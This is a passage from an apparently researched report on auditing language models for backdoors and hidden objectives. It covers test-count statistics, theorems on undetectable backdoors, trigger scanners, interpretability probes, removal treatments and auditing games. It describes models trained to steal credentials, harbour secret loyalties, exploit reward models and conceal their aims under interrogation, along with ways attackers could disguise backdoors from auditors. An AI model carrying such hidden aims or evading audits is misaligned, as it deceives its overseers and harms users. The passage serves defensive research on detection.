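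To show that a day's traffic of *N* prompts will contain fewer than one bad answer on average, the auditor has to show that *p* is below 1/*N*. This takes 3*N* clean tests, or three days' worth of traffic. The number of tests rises with how much people use the model and doesn't depend on its size, although each test costs more to run on a larger model.

### One prompt, many answers

Testers often sample each prompt only once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this misses by giving five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the training. When the models always chose the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests and Microsoft's Phi-4 to 1.0%. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%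 of the requests and Phi-4 to 27.1%.

An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. With 10,000 answers per prompt, even a very rare mistake by the judge would add a prompt to the count, so the true shares may be somewhat lower. The experiment took 3.13 million answers per model, slightly more than the one-in-a-million audit, but covered only 313 prompts. If none of a prompt's 10,000 answers was harmful, that shows only that its rate of harmful answers is below about one in 3,300.

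### Tests that never contain the trigger

The probability *p* that a test prompt triggers the behaviour depends on the pool the auditor draws from. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If every test prompt is set in 2026, *p* is zero for that pool, and the auditor learns no more about 2032 from three billion clean results than from three thousand. Standard benchmarks don't contain the trigger either, so poisoned models can score as well as clean ones on them.

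How likely a trigger is to turn up by chance depends on what the attacker wants. If a share *f* of test prompts contain the trigger, and a triggered prompt produces the behaviour with probability *s*, then *p* = *f* × *s* and the auditor needs about 3/(*f* × *s*) tests. In the agent attack by Hu and colleagues, the largest model ran the attacker's command in 50.9% of single tries when a setup request contained an ordinary kind of file path. If one test prompt in 10,000 were such a request, about 59,000 tests would give a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. Those tests would cost about $300 at half a cent each, or about $29,000 at 50 cents each. For the rare string in the same study, *f* is practically zero, so no budget would cover enough tests.

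If an attacker wants strangers to set off a backdoor by accident, the trigger has to be something that occurs in normal work, so a tester who copies normal work has some chance of finding it. An attacker who can deliver the trigger personally, for example on a web page that the agent will read, can avoid this risk by choosing a trigger that doesn't occur in normal work.

Some conditions are rare in the pool but easy to test once somebody thinks of them. The SilentCall agents stole credentials on at least 99.6% of requests once the date reached the chosen year, so a few requests dated in each of the next thirty years would very probably have exposed them. But an attacker can combine conditions, which multiplies the number of cases to test. Thirty years, 1,000 topics and 100 tools make 3 million combinations, and testing each one once helps only if the right year, topic and tool are all on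 the lists.

### How many triggers there could be

For triggers that are strings of text, the count is simple. A model with a vocabulary of *V* tokens has *V*^*k* possible strings of *k* tokens. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, use it to show how many outputs a model could produce, and the same arithmetic applies to triggers:

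| Tokens in the trigger | Possible strings | Cost of trying each once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,257 | $250 |
| 2 | 2.5 billion | $13 million |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^14 | $630 billion |
| 10 | 10^47 | – |

An auditor can afford to test every possible one-token trigger, and a government could afford to test every two-token trigger, but testing every three-token trigger would be too expensive for either. This assumes that the trigger works anywhere in the prompt and needs nothing else. If it works only in a certain position, or only alongside a certain tool, there are more cases to test. There are fewer if the backdoor also responds to inexact versions of its trigger, which some practical scanners exploit.

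A larger model with the same vocabulary has the same number of strings to test, so this search takes more compute only because each run does.

### Forecasting from a small test

Jones and colleagues tried to predict rare behaviour from tests too small to show it. For each prompt, they measured an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 may look safe in a single test, so the probability is much more informative than a pass or fail.

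They then looked at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. They converted each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, suggests that the score exceeded by only one prompt in *n* should rise linearly with ln *n*. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

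The main test used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 prompts for each. When the risk at 90,000 prompts was forecast from only 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are rough, but they are useful to a developer who would otherwise know only that 900 tests came out clean. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. In the tests of the most dangerous single prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

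The forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same pool, and that the worst prompts in a small test are milder versions of the worst prompts in a large one. A precise backdoor breaks the second assumption, because the behaviour jumps from almost never to almost always when the trigger appears. A line fitted to prompts without the trigger gives no basis for predicting that jump.

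### Estimating what sampling cannot see

*Importance sampling* is an older statistical method for rare events. The tester samples from an altered system in which the event is common, then corrects for the alteration. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. The more the alteration had raised the probability of a harmful answer *x*, the less weight they gave it:

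estimated probability = average of [harmful(*x*) × P_original(*x*) / P_unsafe(*x*)]

Here harmful(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to give some harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as one hundredth. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

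Yang and colleagues retrained the altered model's weights to make the event more common. They tested models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights. For simple events about which tokens appear in the output, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the retraining. That gain would cut the cost of a $15 million audit to less than $20,000.

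Both methods estimate how often a model misbehaves on a prompt the auditor has already chosen. If that prompt doesn't contain the trigger, the true rate is close to zero, and a more efficient method only reaches that estimate sooner. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an auditor can infer little about one prompt from a precise estimate for another.

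*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the harder version of the problem, in which the prompt itself is random. Wu and Hilton, of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, suggest drawing prompts from a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability. The distribution is then certain to include the trigger, and the task becomes estimating an extremely small probability.

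"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests methods for estimating how often a model produces a rare output. It uses three language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight pools of random prompts, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code. More than 4 billion runs per pool identified output tokens that the model chose between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. Each method then had to estimate those rates from about 65,000 runs, a number at which plain sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero.

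One group of methods searched for prompts that led to the rare token and corrected for the search, as in importance sampling. Another method recorded the model's internal activity on 65,000 prompts and split each record into two parts. Treating the parts as independent, it combined every first part with every second part to produce over 4 billion artificial records. Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and searching did best, but the gains were modest. On the four-layer model, the average error score was 2.62 for a constant guess, 2.16 for the recombined records and 1.48 for the best search method. These scores also include a correction fitted using the true probabilities, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

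A more serious weakness for an audit is that when the search finds no prompt that works, it gives an estimate of zero, the same as for a clean model. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this happened often for the rarest tokens. Their alternative breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so that nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a billion. It follows the chain through the model's internal activity instead of its prompts. Its estimates were less biased than those from the recombined records, which tended to be too high. They note that an auditor worried about catastrophe might still prefer the method that overestimates.

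These methods are still far from finding a trigger in a wide pool of prompts. The models had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so if a prompt's tokens are chosen uniformly at random, a particular pair appears at a given position in about one in 2.3 billion prompts. That is already slightly rarer than anything in the experiments, which used models of at most four layers. A ten-token trigger would be more than 10^37 times rarer than the pair.

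The Alignment Research Center hopes to close this gap by reasoning from a model's structure. Its *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The catastrophe's probability is 10^−18, so seeing it once by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Somebody who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about 3 million runs.

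In 2026 the Alignment Research Center reported a first success of this kind in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is one of the simplest kinds of neural network. The researchers estimated its average output from the weights, without running it. Using as much computing as *N* runs would take, they sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30% of the true value. But the weights were random, as they are before training. Training creates the structure in which a backdoor would sit, and the researchers expect trained networks to be much more difficult.

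### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A better testing method might always be found later, unless mathematics rules it out. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some cases it does. They consider a client, such as a bank, that pays an untrusted company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as approved and refused loans. A backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient procedure can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

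A theorem about black-box access assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Under that assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart, and no efficient auditor can tell the two resulting classifiers apart by querying them, or even find one input on which they differ. The 3/*p* rule gives no useful protection against such a backdoor, because the auditor will see no sign of it in any feasible number of tests.

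The theorem about white-box access is stronger but applies to fewer models. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for the best algorithms. It covers a training method called random Fourier features, which produces a network with a single hidden layer. The attacker uses the agreed data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. This can plant a backdoor that an auditor cannot detect even by reading every weight and all of the training data. A similar result holds for another kind of one-layer network, under a different assumption.

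They also proved that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs and doesn't change at all under further training by gradient descent, the standard method. A client therefore can't count on a little extra training to remove a backdoor. However, a network that didn't learn anything would look odd to anyone who tried to fine-tune it, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that an attacker can hide this.

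### Checking each input instead

An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to notice when somebody uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a pool of inputs and an original function *f* from some class of functions. The trigger is then drawn at random from the pool. The attacker writes a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but disagrees with *f* on at most a share *ε* of the pool. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

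With unlimited computing, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is, up to a constant factor in the second term:

max(1/2, 1 − VC × *ε*)

VC is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of yes and no. It measures how flexible the class is. The defender wins almost every time if *ε* is much smaller than 1/VC, so a rarer trigger makes the backdoor easier to catch. Under the 3/*p* rule, by contrast, rarity protects the attacker. Rarity helps the defender here because a function from a limited class must be unusual to depart from normal behaviour on very few inputs. The defender can learn a more normal function from samples and check whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input.

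Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class too. For small decision trees and uniformly random inputs, the defence takes about as long as running the tree once. They also prove that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to include almost any practical program, if one-way functions and a way of scrambling programs called indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can work for every neural network. One might still work for the networks that ordinary training produces.

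With a defence of this kind, the checker would no longer have to search through all possible triggers, but would have to examine every input for as long as the model was in use. If each examination cost as much as one run of the model, running costs would double.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, go further and remove some backdoors without detecting them. Their defences need only black-box access, but the true answers must have a known structure. For example, if the correct rule *f* is linear, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) for any *r*. Instead of giving the model a suspicious input *x*, the user picks *r* at random, asks about *x* + *r* and *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each input looks random on its own, so the trigger almost never reaches the model. According to Christiano and colleagues, the results cover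 functions that are nearly linear or nearly polynomial, and for another mathematical class the defender can build a whole clean model. Nobody knows a comparable structure for good answers to questions in English.

### Which attackers the theorems cover

In the 2022 theorems, the attacker controls the training process or at least its random numbers. A dishonest training company or an insider with enough access has that control. The black-box result works on a finished classifier, so someone who republishes altered weights or breaks into a developer's storage can use it too. A web author or data contractor can't, because they supply only some of the examples, which the developer's algorithm turns into weights. Goldwasser and Kim's paper notes that existing statistical defences suggest an auditor with white-box access could probably detect backdoors made by data poisoning.

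The positive results carry over to weaker attackers more easily. Christiano and colleagues let their attacker change the function in any way that the rules allow, so a defence that beats this attacker also beats one who can only poison data. However, their defender is guaranteed to win only when the trigger is random. They write that planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger. Real attackers, including web authors and contractors who control nothing else, do choose their triggers.

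## Searching a model's weights for an unknown trigger

An auditor with white-box access can measure which parts of an input influence the output, compare the model's internal activity with another model's, or delete parts of the network and see what changes. These tools might work against poisoned data, which the strongest theorems about undetectable backdoors don't cover.

Researchers first searched for unknown triggers in simpler models. In 2019 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started the TrojAI programme, in which teams received sets of clean and backdoored models and tried to tell them apart. A standard method from that period, *trigger inversion*, looks for a small change to the input that pushes a classifier towards one category, then repeats the search for every other category. This is practical with ten categories, but a language model chooses among tens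 of thousands of tokens at every step. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that these methods struggle at that scale.

### Three traces of poisoning

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that starts from what the model has memorised instead of from a list of possible triggers. When they gave a backdoored model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often output one of the examples that had installed the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs generated this way under different sampling settings. Between 42% and 95% of them contained the trigger, depending on the type of model and the backdoor.

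The scanner then has to pick the trigger out of this text. It relies on *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mostly on one another, and the request that follows draws very little on the trigger. The trigger also makes the output less random and the model's usual answer less likely. The scanner combines these signs into a score for each candidate string *x*, averaged over a few ordinary requests:

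score(*x*) = γ × attention from the request to *x* + δ × randomness of the output + ζ × log-probability of the usual answer

The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each sign counts. A low score is suspicious, so the scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring strings and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

A search doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because backdoors also respond to inexact versions. In the smallest model tested in one study, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) report an even looser match in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They gave a version of Llama-3.1-8B a backdoor triggered by a long nonsense string. A completely different made-up word then got past the model's refusals on 33% of harmful requests, compared with 5% when the prompt contained neither the string nor the word.

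Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 of these themselves, using two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile phrase (88%) and five of the six that wrote vulnerable code. In three of the five fixed-phrase models it missed, the scoring step scored pieces of the hostile phrase higher than the trigger. In the other two, the scanner lost the trigger earlier, when it reduced the leaked text to its most common fragments.

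None of the 13 clean models set off the scanner, though one came close to the threshold. Thirteen is too few to establish a low false positive rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would have a 5% chance of passing all 13. At a 21% false positive rate, a scan of 1,000 published models would produce about 200 false alarms. The result for clean models comes from the test for fixed phrases, so it gives no false positive rate for vulnerable code.

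The last step of the method depends on the hidden behaviour, although the paper describes the method as needing no knowledge of it. Only obtaining the leaked text fits that description. For fixed phrases, the scanner checks whether a candidate makes the answers to different questions more alike. For code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of answers with security flaws. The team also weighted the score differently for the two backdoors. A backdoor that stole credentials would need another check.

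A more serious limitation is that half of the examples in the test models' fine-tuning data were poisoned, or about 1,300 for the fixed phrase. Someone who publishes an altered model could well use such a mixture, but an attacker who plants poisoned documents on the web might have only 250 of them among hundreds of billions of tokens. An attacker who edits a few neurons directly, as in Microsoft's Lazarus experiment, leaves no poisoned examples for the model to memorise.

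*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of memorised poison after installing backdoors with data in which about 5% of the examples contained the trigger. This suggests that leakage can be weaker, but the lower share of poison may not be the only reason, because the triggers depended on what the user meant instead of on a fixed string.

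Microsoft lists further limits in its account of the research. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who reaches a model only through a company's servers can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss triggers that a developer has planted to mark a model as its own. According to the paper, an attacker could also train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, so the scanner would no longer benefit from them.

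Within those limits, the scanner is a shortcut, because its cost depends on how much text the model leaks and hardly at all on how many triggers are possible. At the earlier price of half a cent per answer, its 510 outputs cost about $2.50. For fixed phrases, it scores each candidate on three requests and ten tokens of output. An older scanner, BAIT, takes longer as the model's vocabulary grows, and in the team's tests it failed to finish within 24 hours on the smallest models.

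### Trying candidates one at a time

If a model leaks nothing useful, an auditor can still search for the trigger directly. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. It assumed that the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no clean version of the model and no assurance that a backdoor exists. The planted behaviours were answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, adopting a hostile tone and disparaging one particular person.

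Some of the searches used gradients to improve a short string step by step. The basic version adjusted a five-token string at the end of the prompt to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to a harmful request. These methods never recovered a planted trigger. They found *jailbreaks* instead, which are strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Any string that produces the behaviour satisfies the search, and jailbreaks far outnumber triggers.

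A cruder method did better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 tokens, chosen at random from the model's vocabulary, to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. On Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger for answering harmful requests worked 97% of the time.

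But the researchers had put the planted trigger into the pool themselves, and they tried every candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The test therefore shows that an auditor could recognise the trigger after trying it, but not that the auditor would have tried it. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a given one-token trigger less than a fifth of the time, and would never include a trigger longer than one token.

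The number of prompts grows quickly once the auditor has to guess more:

| Search | Prompts to score | Cost at half a cent each |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 tokens, one position, one behaviour | 3.6 million | $18,000 |
| The same tokens, three positions, four behaviours | 43 million | $216,000 |
| All ordered pairs of the tokens, one position, one behaviour | 86 billion | $430 million |

An auditor can reduce these figures by trying each candidate on five prompts and keeping only those that work every time. The first stage of the cheapest search would then cost $600, though testing all pairs would still cost $14 million. A trigger that works on 97% of prompts would have an 86% chance of passing this screening, but a weaker one that works on 40% would have only a 1% chance.

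False alarms add to the work. On the same version of Llama that had the 97% trigger, the typical random token produced the harmful behaviour 53% of the time. In one 4-billion-weight model, the trigger ranked 345th, behind other strings that worked better. Hughes and colleagues consider a model suspicious if almost anything can jailbreak it. This weakness may be a good reason not to use the model, but it doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, because careless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals.

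To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how strongly the model's refusal mechanism depends on its weights and its input together. In mathematical terms, if *B* is the strength of the refusal signal, *θ* the weights and *x* the input, they calculated the largest singular value, *σ*, of the mixed second derivative:

*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂*θ* ∂*x*

*ρ* = *σ* with the candidate ÷ *σ* without it

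A backdoor trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, which lowers *ρ*. Keeping only candidates with *ρ* at or below 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The paper gives the threshold as 0.70 in its methods and 0.80 in its results, so the filter needs testing on models that weren't used to choose the threshold.

The researchers also suggest watching for odd scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Backdoors shifted these scores by up to 10%, in different directions for different behaviours. But the researchers measured these shifts against a matching clean model, which the auditor in their scenario doesn't have.

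### Triggers with a meaning

A trigger can also be a subject or a style. When Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to phrases referring to one US president, it also responded to the names of two others, up to 97% of the time. The backdoor had spread to a whole category, which gives an auditor more chances to trigger it.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers, assuming the auditor already knows the harmful action. They searched for a change in the model's internal activity that produces the action, then compared that change with known concepts. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

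Haselhorst and colleagues don't assume that the auditor knows the action. Their method compares the suspect model with a public model that the auditor believes to be clean. The auditor fine-tunes the clean model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect as closely as possible. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to copy the suspect's ordinary behaviour and not its backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for places where they still differ:

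score(*x*) = sum over layers of the distance between the two models' activations on *x*

In the main example, the suspect model misbehaved only when the user expressed an obsession with a particular series of novels. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. A group that merely mentioned the series scored 6 standard deviations above average, and a group about obsession with other fiction scored 2.7 above. Someone reading the highest-scoring prompts would have had a good clue to the trigger without ever typing it.

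The auditor still needs prompts close enough in meaning to the trigger. The researchers included a few groups of such prompts, reasoning that any large collection of ordinary prompts would contain them. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, no prompts are close to it in meaning, and they don't expect the method to find it. The method also identified political censorship less clearly than the backdoors. For DeepSeek-7B, it ranked none of the relevant groups in the top ten.

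The audit ranks groups of prompts, and some groups would rank highest even in a clean model, so a person has to read the top 5%, which is 26 groups, and decide whether they have anything in common. The computing is cheap by comparison, because each audit needs only a short fine-tuning run. That run is about the same size as one that installs a backdoor, which was estimated earlier at about $5. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and nobody knows how closely one model can match another at much larger sizes.

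Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect model to resemble the clean one. They conclude, correctly, that the attacker can't hide the backdoor without weakening it, but a weakened backdoor may be good enough for the attacker. In one run, the group that mentioned the novels dropped from first place to 31st, just outside the top 5%, while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. It also activated on 8% of prompts where it shouldn't have, which ordinary testing might reveal. The experiment covered only this backdoor.

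Hughes and colleagues tried a similar disguise by keeping the model's activity on ordinary prompts close to the original model's. Hostile-tone backdoors still worked about 68% of the time on average, excluding runs in which the training wrecked the model, but backdoors against refusals worked only about 9% of the time. The disguise roughly doubled the computing needed, which is a small obstacle when the original run costs a few dollars.

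### Detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour

A model's internal activity can also show when a backdoor is triggered. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on models with the backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the probes accurately distinguished benign from poisoned behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues describe the probes' training material as generic pairs of contrasting texts, so building them required little information.

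But a probe only classifies the input the model is processing. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that an auditor would still need to find prompts that set off the backdoor, which is the original problem. Probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use, when the attacker supplies the trigger. Running a simple classifier on each input adds almost no computation.

Another approach tries to break a model's activity into parts that a person can interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained such autoencoders on language models with 1 and 8 billion weights whose backdoors switched the output from English to French or German. They looked for features that respond to the trigger but not to translation requests or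 ordinary text.

In the larger model, the researchers found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but many of these had no control over the model's output. In the parts of the network that handle attention, for example, a feature could identify the French trigger with a perfect score, yet removing the selected features didn't stop the model from switching to French. But removing selected features from the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, cut the rate of French output on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Adding one of those features to ordinary English prompts produced French 89% of the time.

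So an auditor who finds a feature that responds to a trigger may have good evidence of a backdoor but no way to turn it off. Removing features could completely suppress the German backdoor, but adding them almost never produced German in the main experiments. The researchers attribute this to how little German the models had seen in training.

Antoun and colleagues also tried to approximate a blind audit by training autoencoders on text that never contained the triggers. Some of the features detected triggered prompts fairly well, and others could switch the model into French or German. But the researchers used the known triggers to pick out the features that detected triggered prompts. Without the triggers, an auditor would have found a feature for writing French, which any bilingual model may have. The researchers also needed comparisons with triggered prompts to identify the path from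 trigger to behaviour.

The method may also be hard to scale. Each autoencoder in the main experiments trained on 4 billion tokens of text. The method did not work reliably on a model with 24 billion weights, and the researchers could not afford many more attempts.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to identify the trigger if a cheap treatment makes it harmless. *Sleeper Agents* showed that ordinary safety training can fail to do this, but several newer methods do better in tests on small models.

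Iwahana and colleagues remove an unknown backdoor by adding a second one and training it away. The defender trains the model to misbehave in response to a "dummy" trigger they chose, then trains it to behave well when that trigger appears. The second step also removes most of the hidden backdoor, because different triggers with the same purpose change the model's activity in similar ways. In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction.

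The main experiments used 200 examples to install the dummy backdoor and another 200 to remove it, so the treatment probably costs no more than a poisoning run. On Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden triggers had success rates of 1% to 7% after the treatment, compared with 24% to 92% after four other treatments, including pruning and fine-tuning on refusals. A fifth, BEEAR, reduced one backdoor's success rate to 8% but lowered the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10.

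The defender has to know what the attacker wanted the model to do. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. A cautious defender could repeat the method for several likely goals, but each round might damage the model a little more. One round on a downloaded Mistral model lowered its helpfulness score from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. Iwahana and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the method.

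Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, have a different defender in mind, one who hired an untrusted company to fine-tune a model. This defender still has the original model and some clean data. They train a small clean version and blend its weights with those of the suspect. In the simplest form of blending:

merged weights = *t* × clean weights + (1 − *t*) × suspect weights

The method also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. Someone who downloads a model without having a trusted original can't use this approach. A defender with plenty of clean data could train their own version, but Chen and colleagues needed less than a tenth of the training examples.

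*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for strings that make harmful requests look harmless inside the model. These strings don't have to match the real trigger, because other strings can set off the same backdoor. The method then disables the roughly 0.1% of neurons that respond most strongly. The models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance.

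| Treatment | What the defender needs | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy backdoor (Iwahana and colleagues), three model families | The attacker's goal | 55% to 93% | 0% to 7% |
| Merging (Chen and colleagues), text classification | The original model and clean data | 57% to 100% | 0% to 6.6% |
| Neuron pruning (Li and colleagues), six models | Harmful requests for comparison | Not a single range | Cut by more than 95% |

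Less selective pruning works much worse. Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads from their models, which reduced the success of backdoors that suppress refusals from about 21% to 10% and lowered the models' score on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Backdoors that changed the tone were harder to remove. In some cases, removing 90% of a model raised their success from 46% to between 61% and 81%, even though its general knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

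Even a low residual response rate can matter, since an agent that responds to its trigger 1% of the time has a 63% chance of responding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Iwahana and colleagues used 99 test prompts, so their 1% is a single prompt, and even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

Treating a model is therefore much cheaper than searching for an arbitrary trigger, at least for a defender who can guess the attacker's goal. But all these researchers could measure how much of the backdoor remained because they knew the triggers. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can check that the treated model still does its ordinary work, but can't test whether the backdoor is gone.

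## Investigating a model for hidden aims

Some unwanted behaviour has no trigger for a scanner to recover. A model might favour one company's products, or one government's interests, whenever the subject comes up. In the most worrying case, which researchers call a *secret loyalty*, the model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation, its *principal*, while appearing to work normally. Because both the circumstances and the harmful act can vary, an auditor has to work out from scattered evidence what the model tends to do.

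A disposition also costs the attacker more than a simple backdoor. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned open Qwen models to encourage extreme acts that would help one politician, but only in users who already held extreme views. A fixed-trigger backdoor trained the same way worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. The loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations to work about 70% of the time. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per conversation and the earlier price of $10 per million tokens, writing the examples would cost about $9 for the backdoor and $600 for the loyalty.

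### An auditing game with human teams

In an *auditing game*, one group trains a model to have a hidden aim and other groups try to identify that aim. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in March 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The model's aim was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting flaws in them.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains how Marks and colleagues made the model. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 unusual preferences that reward models supposedly have, such as for chocolate in recipes or film recommendations at the end of an answer. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model to act on most of these preferences and to conceal why.

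*AuditBench* reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. This is encouraging, but with only four teams and one model, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. Unlike an auditor of an ordinary model, the teams also had good reason to expect that there was something to find.

Marks and colleagues also tried two ways of questioning the model outside its role as an assistant. Something about the reward-model flaws came out in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person description of "the assistant". At the higher rate, an auditor could draw 26 samples for a few cents and have a 95% chance of seeing a clue.

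In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues released an open version of the test model, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. They used the same invented documents but replaced the reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They kept five of the odd preferences out of this later training, and the model learned to exploit those too. This suggests it had learned a general aim rather than a list of habits.

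Both questioning methods failed on the new model. An automated interrogator could easily get the model to confess before its final round of training. That round trained it to resist interrogation, and confessions fell almost to zero, even when the interrogator was given the secret. The cheap questioning methods may therefore have worked on the original model only because its concealment training was less thorough.

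Looking inside the model gave a better lead. Sheshadri and colleagues used a public sparse autoencoder and found one feature that was active on the invented documents and whenever the model exploited a reward-model flaw. But they already knew what they were looking for, and the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical text. They did not run a game with the new model, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have led a team to the answer.

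### Handing the investigation to agents

Researchers can rerun an AI agent from scratch as often as they like, whereas human auditors can play an auditing game only once because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic therefore built three auditing agents in 2025 and tested them on models with implanted behaviours.

Their *investigator* chats with the model, searches its training data and uses interpretability tools to examine its internal activity. On the model from the human game, it found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early theories, so the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. At least one of four independent investigators would find the objective 43% of the time, since 1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43. If the researchers pooled more than four, the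 combining agent probably missed some correct answers among the wrong ones.

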